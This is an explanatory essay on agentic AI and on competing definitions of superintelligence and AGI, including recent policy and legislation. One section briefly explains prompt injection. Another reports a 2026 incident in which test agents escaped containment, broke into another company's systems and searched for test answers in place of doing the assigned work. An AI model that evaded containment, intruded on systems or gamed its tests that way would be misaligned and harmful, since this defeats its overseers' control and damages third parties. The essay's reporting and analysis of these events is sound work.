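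The number of agents is a poor test of whether a system is agentic. If the library agent handed its testing to a second copy of the same model, it would still pursue the same goal by the same actions. Shavit and colleagues' definition of agentic AI systems doesn't mention multiple agents, and Staufer and colleagues treat single products as agentic. Groups of agents do differ from single agents. They can divide a task and check one another's work, and they can fail in ways a single agent can't, for example when two agents edit the same file. It is simpler to use "agentic AI" for the whole category and "multi-agent system" where having several agents matters.

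Official bodies haven't settled the question. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* collects the most common features in existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI" and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the working paper was released in February 2026 and distinguishes agentic AI from individual AI agents. The paper surveys how people use the terms, and its definitions are not binding.

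Singapore doesn't separate the terms in this way. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for companies that deploy agents. Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises the framework's definition of agentic AI as AI agents that plan, reason and act by themselves to pursue goals "on behalf of users". Under this definition, a single agent counts as agentic AI. The quoted phrase suits a guide for businesses, but it describes an agent's purpose, and an agent may also do things that no user wanted.

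NIST, the US standards agency, uses the loosest wording. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the next generation of AI as "AI agents capable of autonomous actions". The initiative aims to make such agents secure and able to work with one another. Those aims don't require an exact definition of an agent, but a law that imposed duties on agents would need one.

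### When output becomes action

Chatbots do most of their harm through people who act on their output. A chatbot can recommend a bad trade or write malicious code, but someone has to place the order or run the program. An agent with the right tools can take those steps itself, so a person may not get the chance to notice the mistake.

Agents are also exposed to an attack called prompt injection. The scaffold puts the text of a web page into the same input as the user's instructions, so the model may follow commands hidden on the page. Staufer and colleagues found documented vulnerabilities of this kind in two of the five browser agents in their catalogue.

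Agents are more likely to make a mistake on longer tasks. If a task requires n correct steps in a row, and an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
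| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Small improvements therefore matter a great deal on long tasks. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes little difference over 10 steps, but over 100 steps it raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%.

The formula assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, which is often false. In the library example, the agent's edit in step 4 broke the reminder emails. That mistake counts as failure under the formula, but the test exposed it and the agent repaired it in the next step.

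If e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the share of errors that the agent detects and repairs, the chance of success over n steps becomes (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, an agent that repairs half of its errors succeeds about 61% of the time. One that repairs nine out of ten succeeds about 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

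Even this version is too simple, because repairs take extra steps and can introduce new mistakes. The value of r also varies widely between tasks. Software tests reveal many errors within seconds, but an agent that books a hotel in the wrong town may receive a normal confirmation. Some mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, can't be undone even if the agent notices them immediately.

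Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* lists error recovery among the things that make agents powerful. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the claim is too general to give a value for r. Testing agents on whole tasks provides better evidence than calculating from guessed step reliabilities, because the results reflect both the errors and the repairs.

People can correct some of an agent's errors. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes, but also note that an approver who has stopped paying attention may agree to everything. On very complex material, they add, a user's intervention could introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

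### Use and oversight

Staufer and colleagues describe agents that the public could use at the end of 2025. To be included, an agent had to take a high-level instruction, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. They used language models to search for candidates and found 95, of which 30 met all the criteria: 12 chat products, 13 business platforms and 5 browser agents. Most appeared or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Companies advertised them mainly for research, for office processes such as sales and support, and for filling in forms or making bookings online.

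Whether an agent asks for human approval usually depends on the risk of the action. Some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before logging in or paying. The browser agents Comet and Browser Use gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four agents that acted autonomously. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all agents at once.

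Records of agents' actions vary just as much. Ten of the 30 agents provide a detailed trace of their actions, and six show only a summary of their reasoning. The companies that supply the models may not see the whole process either. Anthropic can follow complete sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent. For agents that customers build on its models, it analyses single actions but can't connect them into longer sequences.

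Other people online often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents tell users or third parties by default that they are interacting with AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

Developers published less about safety than about features. Of 240 safety-related entries in the catalogue, 135 had no public information. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model, and only three had documented tests by outsiders. Test results for the model alone are a weak substitute for testing the agent, since tools, memory and permissions all affect what an agent does.

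Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't test the agents, so a missing entry may mean that a company has a safeguard but hasn't described it. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The catalogue stops at 31 December 2025 and leaves out agents that companies use only internally.

### The Hugging Face break-in

One group of such internal agents caused the best-known agent incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research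 model running with reduced safeguards.

The agents had a test to pass. Hugging Face's investigators believe that one agent inferred that the site might hold solutions to the test and went looking for them instead of solving the assigned problem. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and appeared somewhat cautious in exploring what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). An agent can therefore do damage without intending to, if breaking into a system looks like a useful step towards its goal.

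IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports about 17,600 recovered actions over several days, with roughly two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face. The company found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking ability, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. The known losses were limited, but the harm was serious because software had entered another company's systems without permission and gained access that could have led to much worse.

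None of this required superintelligence. OpenAI described the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its existing models. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, spoke about the attack at a conference in Helsinki. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish news report on his talk, describes some of the attempts as clumsy. The attack was unusual because of the number of simultaneous attempts, with up to 700 agents taking part.

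Here the probabilities compound in the agents' favor, because most failed attempts did them little harm and one success could be enough. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. The real agents shared information, so their chances were not independent, but a large group can still succeed where each member would usually fail.

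The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary commercial agents, because OpenAI had asked these models to attack software and had reduced their safeguards, which the maker of a shopping assistant would not do. But it does show that a developer can lose control of its own agents during a test meant to contain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier cases in which its models exploited security flaws and left their test environments.

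In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations. The state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. It also alleges that during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, the company detected an agent's escape within minutes, but no automatic rule stopped the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

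## Artificial superintelligence: definitions and hard cases

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to be much better than the best physicist at physics, the best novelist at writing novels and the best negotiator at negotiating. It would also have to be much better than people at designing machines, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on this ability.

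Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass people at all intellectual activities, so one that did so at everything except telling jokes would not qualify. Most later definitions relax this requirement.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Skill at calculation alone therefore isn't enough. He left open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it is a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

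In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed this to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version omits "the best". Bostrom's discussion shows that he still means an intellect far beyond the best humans, but someone who reads the sentence alone could take "humans" to mean average ones.

The book also divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom estimates that one running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence thinks at least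 as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. Bostrom explains this last form by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still be unable to do algebra.

Bostrom thinks any one of these forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. Even if he is right, the forms can differ greatly in what they can do at first.

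### Newer definitions

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade performance by percentile. Their "Competent" grade means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. "Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system that writes English with fluent writers of English, not with everyone. The top grade, "Superhuman", means outperforming every human. They call a system artificial superintelligence if it does this across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

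This definition sets no margin, so a system that only just beat the best person at each task would qualify, although it would fall short of Good's "far surpass". Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might also do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (March 2026) quotes this demand and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters.

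"All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together. No individual can design a modern processor from start to finish, but a company with thousands of engineers can. An AI might therefore outperform every individual at processor design and still be much worse at it than an existing company.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, needed milestones defined precisely enough to forecast when they would be reached. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. One, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The definition covers one occupation, so an AI that meets it need not be a superintelligence. The company might also prefer the AI researchers because they are cheaper, faster or more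 numerous, rather than because they have better ideas.

SAR leaves out teams of people and AI, which most companies would choose. A company could prefer AI alone to people alone and still get its best results from a mixed team, much as a builder who prefers a crane to ten labourers still employs labourers.

The second milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is much broader. Lifland and colleagues describe it once as AI that can automate all white-collar work and once as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. These definitions are not quite the same, because an AI could automate an accountant's job by being adequate and cheap, without being better than the best accountants. An AI that beats experts at *virtually* all tasks could also still leave a few that only people can do, and one such task may be enough to keep a person in a job.

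The project treats superintelligence as a further step. In its forecasting model, a superintelligence must outperform the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median professional chess player had a rating of 2,500 and the best had 2,850, a superintelligence would need a rating of 2,850 + 2 × 350, or 3,550. This is a rare attempt to put a number on "greatly", but it works only where such gaps can be measured on a meaningful scale, as they can in chess but not in diplomacy or poetry.

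### Four choices

The definitions differ in which tasks they cover, whether those tasks include physical work, whom they compare the AI with and how much better the AI must be.

| Definition | Which tasks? | Compared with whom? | By what margin? | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | All intellectual activities | The best person at each | Far | No |
| Bostrom (1998) | Practically every field | The best human brains | Much | No |
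| Bostrom (2014) | Virtually all domains of interest | "Humans" | Greatly | No |
| Bostrom's collective form | Many very general domains | Any existing cognitive system | Vastly | No |
| Morris and colleagues, top general grade | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Every human | Any lead | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "All humans" | Significantly | No |
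| SAR | AI research | The best human researchers, without AI | Enough for a company to prefer the AI | No |
| TED-AI | Virtually all tasks, or all white-collar work | Top human experts | Any lead | No, if it means white-collar work |

None of these definitions clearly uses the median person as its standard, though Bostrom's 2014 wording doesn't rule that out. Only his definition of collective superintelligence clearly includes organisations in the comparison, since he counts a large company or the scientific community as an existing cognitive system, and this makes it the hardest standard in the table to meet.

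The exclusion of physical work matters because a superintelligence might know exactly how to repair a leaking pipe but have no means of doing it. Many jobs also mix cognitive and physical work. A surgeon's diagnosis is cognitive and the cut is physical, but deciding where to cut next during the operation is partly both.

The definition "AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive work" follows Bostrom's 2014 definition in requiring a large lead across nearly all cognitive work, and his 1998 definition in comparing AI with the best humans. It is stricter than TED-AI because it requires a large lead, and looser than Good's definition because it allows a few exceptions.

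### AGI definitions vary in the same ways

Artificial general intelligence usually sets a lower standard than superintelligence, but people disagree about how low. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological theory of human abilities, to divide this definition into ten equally weighted areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and speed.

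On this scale GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored about 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, as expected, because their weights don't change while people use them. Counting every ability equally is a matter of judgement. An AI that could store no lasting memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90%, which seems close to a well-educated adult, but most employers would hesitate to hire someone who couldn't remember the previous day's work.

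Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure cognitive ability rather than the machinery that carries out an AI's decisions. They also compare the AI with one person, not the whole economy.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, this includes physical work, since people pay for a great deal of building, cleaning and nursing. The definition leaves out unpaid work and requires autonomy, which Morris and colleagues deliberately keep separate from capability. In their scheme, "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

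An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot might therefore count as AGI under the definitions from Hendrycks et al. and Morris et al. Whether it met the definition in OpenAI's charter would depend on how much valuable work is physical.

These differences also affect the distance between AGI and superintelligence. No well-educated adult reads a hundred languages or knows the basics of every science. An AI that matched such an adult in all ten areas would almost certainly exceed every human in some of them, because today's weaker models already have wider general knowledge than any individual. The remaining step to superintelligence could be small in those areas and very large in others, so AGI and superintelligence are less clearly separate stages than the phrase "AGI first, then ASI" implies.

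### A formula for intelligence

All of these definitions use people as the measuring stick, and most don't specify exactly which tasks count. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the paper by Morris and colleagues, tried to avoid both problems with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then wrote it as a formula:

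Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for universal intelligence, the score that the formula gives.
- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed and done so far.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that says how well the agent is doing.
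- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

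The agent takes every possible test, and simpler tests count for more. Legg and Hutter weighted the tests this way to apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

To see how strongly the weights favour simple environments, suppose there are only three, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
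|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.119 | 0.117 |

Agent B does far better in two of the three environments, but agent A gets the higher score because it does slightly better in the simplest one. Real environments such as a law firm or a city street would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so each would have almost no effect on the total. There are very many complex environments, and skill may carry over between them, but the formula doesn't give extra weight to the ones people care about.

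Nobody can compute the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through all environments in order and stops at the first one whose shortest description is longer than a billion bits. But this short program would itself be a description of that environment, and it would be much shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

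The sum also has infinitely many terms, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every K by at most a fixed amount, but that can be enough to change which agent scores higher. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this makes the measure "entirely subjective". This is a serious criticism of a formula meant to be universal, especially coming from Hutter, who helped invent it.

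Legg and Joel Veness approximated the idea in 2011 by testing simple learning programs on randomly generated environments. But even an exact score would not identify a superintelligence, because nobody knows what the best human would score and the formula has no threshold at which superintelligence begins. Its main contribution is to show that one can define intelligence in general without mentioning people, even though one cannot measure it exactly.

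### Four hard cases

**A chess engine** is the easiest of the four cases. It is superhuman at only one task, and Bostrom says a chess program is not a superintelligence. The engine would also score very low on the Legg-Hutter formula, because it can only choose chess moves and would collect little reward in most other environments.

**A system that proves famous theorems but fails at ordinary errands** is harder to classify. It might settle problems mathematicians have worked on for a century but be unable to plan a family holiday reliably, because it forgets that one child is allergic to nuts and books a hotel for the wrong week. Such a system is plausible, since AI has already produced new results in mathematics while making elementary mistakes elsewhere.

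A system that excels only at mathematics clearly fails Good's definition. Whether it has "virtually all" abilities depends partly on how one counts them. If a list contains ten branches of mathematics and 90 kinds of everyday work, the system passes 10% of it. If each branch of mathematics is then divided into 100 specialities, the system passes 1,000 out of 1,090, or 92%, without having improved. The list therefore needs a consistent basis, such as the hours people spend on each kind of work. By that standard, the system isn't close to being a superintelligence.

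It could still be a SAR, because AI research depends heavily on mathematics and programming, and not on everyday tasks such as booking hotels. But research also involves many practical tasks, such as noticing that a data file is out of date, remembering why an earlier experiment failed and asking a colleague before using her computers. An AI that fails at similar tasks in daily life may well fail at these too.

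**A million fast copies of an expert-level AI** is the most disputed case. Suppose each copy performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in every field, which Morris and colleagues grade as "Expert", and works 1,000 times as fast as a person. Together the copies do a billion years of expert work every year, but none of them has an idea that a good human expert couldn't have.

Bostrom's forms fit this case well. One copy would be a speed superintelligence, and the million would be a collective superintelligence if they could coordinate, but neither would be a quality superintelligence. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, whether the copies count as superintelligent depends on whether the test has a time limit. Given one hour to write a textbook, the copies would outperform everybody. If each author had ten years and the judges looked only at quality, a single copy would lose to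 the best human author.

The two descriptions of TED-AI also give different results here, because the copies could probably automate all white-collar work, but an individual copy isn't better than top human experts. The copies would very likely qualify as SAR, because few companies would prefer a few hundred brilliant people to a billion researcher-years.

It is hard to say how much such a group could achieve. Some work doesn't divide well. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, though the game was difficult and lasted 62 moves. Other work has to wait for physical processes. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, thinking 1,000 times as fast shortens it to 1.009 years. This is about ten times as fast overall, and thinking even faster would help little.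 A tenfold speedup is still enormous, and the copies could run many projects at once.

**A company of people with strong AI tools** might outperform any individual at a very wide range of tasks. Bostrom excluded ordinary companies in 1998, arguing that a company or the scientific community is not an intellect, and that such groups are worse than a single person at many things, since nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 definition of collective superintelligence can include groups, but only if they vastly outperform any existing system, so a company that is merely better than its competitors doesn't qualify.

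AI tools may weaken both of Bostrom's objections. For example, a company with a good enough AI spokesman could hold a conversation in real time. But the other definitions concern what an AI can do, so the tools' contribution has to be separated from the staff's. A practical way to do this is to imagine removing the staff. If the work would continue at the same standard, the AI was doing it, rather than serving as a strong tool for good employees.

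| Case | Bostrom | Morris and colleagues, top general grade | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No |
| Theorem prover that fails at errands | No | No | Possibly | No |
| A million fast expert-level copies | Yes, as speed and collective forms | Only if speed counts | Very likely | Depends on the wording |
| Company of people with AI tools | No, unless it vastly exceeds any existing system | No | No | No |

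The theorem prover and the million copies show that a system could change the world while meeting only some definitions of superintelligence, or possibly none. People who argue about whether superintelligence is near should therefore say whether they would count a very large number of fast, competent systems as superintelligence. Those who would can reasonably expect it sooner than those who count only Bostrom's quality form.

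### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". This gives "superintelligence" a different meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as rebranding AI with an existing term of art.

The order's text, which Hindustan Times printed in full, defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so it sets no new standard of capability. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and chess engines both meet this definition. Of the four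 hard cases, only the company's human staff would clearly fall outside it.

Trump had explained his reasons a week earlier at the United Nations, saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". According to a White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new name conveys the "true capabilities" of today's technologies. Hindustan Times reports that the change is meant to improve AI's public image, at a time when 71% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred stricter guardrails.

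The new usage makes some official statements hard to interpret. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the council that prosperity would come from "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence, responsible companies that build it". If he meant the word in the new sense, he was recommending that countries use AI, but in the older sense he would have been endorsing a technology that doesn't exist and that many scientists want to ban.

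The US government has also used the term in the name of a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The name is not evidence that the government believes anyone has built a superintelligence.

The order covers letters, websites, reports and similar executive-branch documents, but it doesn't require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, and it can't change a statute. According to Mondaq, federal language may now diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes, which still use the term "AI".

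A narrower definition could follow. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the advanced capabilities described in the order's opening section. It might cover only the most capable systems and leave out spam filters. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. The order requires him to send the proposal to the president but does not require him to publish it, and only Congress could turn it into law.

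### The bill to ban superintelligence

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Their definition changed during September. The definition in an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a "broad range" of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. It arguably already described the best chatbots, which match ordinary people at a broad range of tasks.

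By 23 September the standard was higher. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that requires the AI to exceed human performance "across most domains". This is still a lower standard than Bostrom's, because "most" is weaker than "virtually all", the bill sets no margin, and "human" could mean an average person.

Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This criterion is about danger rather than general intelligence, so a system that was brilliant at hacking and military planning could meet it while being useless at medicine and music. That is defensible in a law meant to prevent catastrophe, but it means the bill's "superintelligence" includes systems that no researcher's definition would.

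The bill would also ban systems with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, lists another, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

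Reason argues that the ban would therefore apply to AI that companies have already built, and cites a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". This argument is strong on what the bill covers but weaker as a claim that the sponsors made a mistake, since they also want to pause advanced AI development and Casar himself drew attention to the ban on precursors. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

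The bill's wording could have severe consequences. According to the sponsors' summary, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty." Reason notes that criminal liability covers reckless as well as intentional violations. But the bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

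The president and the sponsors were soon using "superintelligence" to mean different things. At the UN, Trump promised that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar replied that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people". Trump had just announced that he was using the word for AI in general, but the exchange makes it sound as though he had endorsed the systems that Casar wants to outlaw. The two do disagree about how strictly to regulate AI.

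### Superintelligence as a product

Companies use the term in their own ways. In June 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter called *Personal Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". He described an assistant that knows its users well and helps them achieve their goals, create things and be better friends, perhaps through glasses that capture what the wearer sees.

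The letter doesn't define superintelligence, and most of what it describes wouldn't require AI that greatly outperforms the best humans. A patient assistant with a good memory and ordinary social skills could help someone be a better friend. Investors and prospective employees can tell from the word how ambitious Meta is, but they can't use it to check whether the company has succeeded.

Microsoft's 2025 article *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* applies the term to a single profession, describing an AI system for diagnosing difficult cases. Under Bostrom's definition, even a system that diagnosed every illness better than any doctor would not be a superintelligence, because it would be superhuman in only one field, like a chess engine.

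## What it means to call superintelligence speculative

Superintelligence is speculative today in three senses. No existing AI greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive work, there is no agreed test for superintelligence, and claims about it extrapolate beyond what anyone has measured. "Speculative" can also mean improbable. Superintelligence may or may not be improbable, and the other three senses don't imply that it is.

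### No example, no test, no direct measurement

The companies working on superintelligence mostly describe it as a future technology. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes standards for developers to share "as we approach superintelligence", so OpenAI evidently doesn't think anyone has built it yet.

Researchers haven't agreed on a test for superintelligence. OpenAI's closest approximation to an IQ score for models is perplexity, which it wants to use alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token in a text, using the same penalty that developers use in pretraining. A model that gave each actual next token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and comparing two models' perplexity on the same text is reasonable,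 but no score corresponds to the best human physicist or negotiator.

Some critics doubt that a test is possible. An opinion piece at ITWeb objects that "superintelligence" collapses speed, recall, reasoning, understanding and judgement into one property that can simply be increased. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers a similar objection by noting that size is just as hard to define. It's unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This is a good answer for very large gaps, but it helps less with borderline systems, such as a million fast copies of an expert-level AI, and the first candidates for superintelligence may well be borderline.

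The claim is also an extrapolation from test scores, however good those scores are. Researchers measure AI mostly on tasks that people have already solved or can at least grade, while a superintelligence would have to do much harder work across a much wider range.

None of this makes superintelligence improbable. Nobody has verifiably lived to 123, for example, but somebody probably will this century. There is still a sensible case for starting from a low probability. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But specific evidence can move that initial estimate a long way.

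In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "speculative" in a narrower sense. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It would either hit or miss, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also count catastrophe from AI that acts against its developers' intent as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war.

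The AI Futures Project replies that the two categories differ only in degree, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. Its more important objection is that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were sure they were safe. That seems right, and it applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, because astronomers kept watching the asteroid YR4 even though the risk of an impact was speculative.

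### A chain reaction and a fusion plant

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". That month the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, and each of those did the same to another nucleus, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way, and his early searches for one failed.

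In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that each split released more than one neutron on average. A reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine".

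Fusion power looked better supported at the start, because fusion already powered the sun and the hydrogen bomb. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1958 British scientists thought they had achieved fusion in a machine called ZETA, but they withdrew the claim within months. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, though the lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released. There is still no commercial fusion power station.

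Szilard lacked one fact about nature, and once physicists had it, the remaining engineering was difficult but fairly quick. Fusion researchers knew the basic physics but then met one obstacle after another in keeping the fuel hot and confined. People who expect superintelligence soon tend to think that AI is roughly where nuclear physics was in 1939, with the essential discovery already made. Many sceptics expect progress towards superintelligence to be more like progress in fusion.

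We can't tell from two chosen examples how often speculative technologies arrive on time. The AI Futures Project faces the same problem with its example, the early spread of COVID-19. In March 2020 some people extrapolated the growth in cases and correctly expected a pandemic, while others trusted the base rate, meaning how rarely such things had happened before. The project concedes that a critic could instead pick the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. But its argument depends only on some alarms being true and on people being able to prepare before they know which ones.

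### Chalmers's argument

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was only a few sentences long. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote it as a set of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, uses three terms:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
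- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
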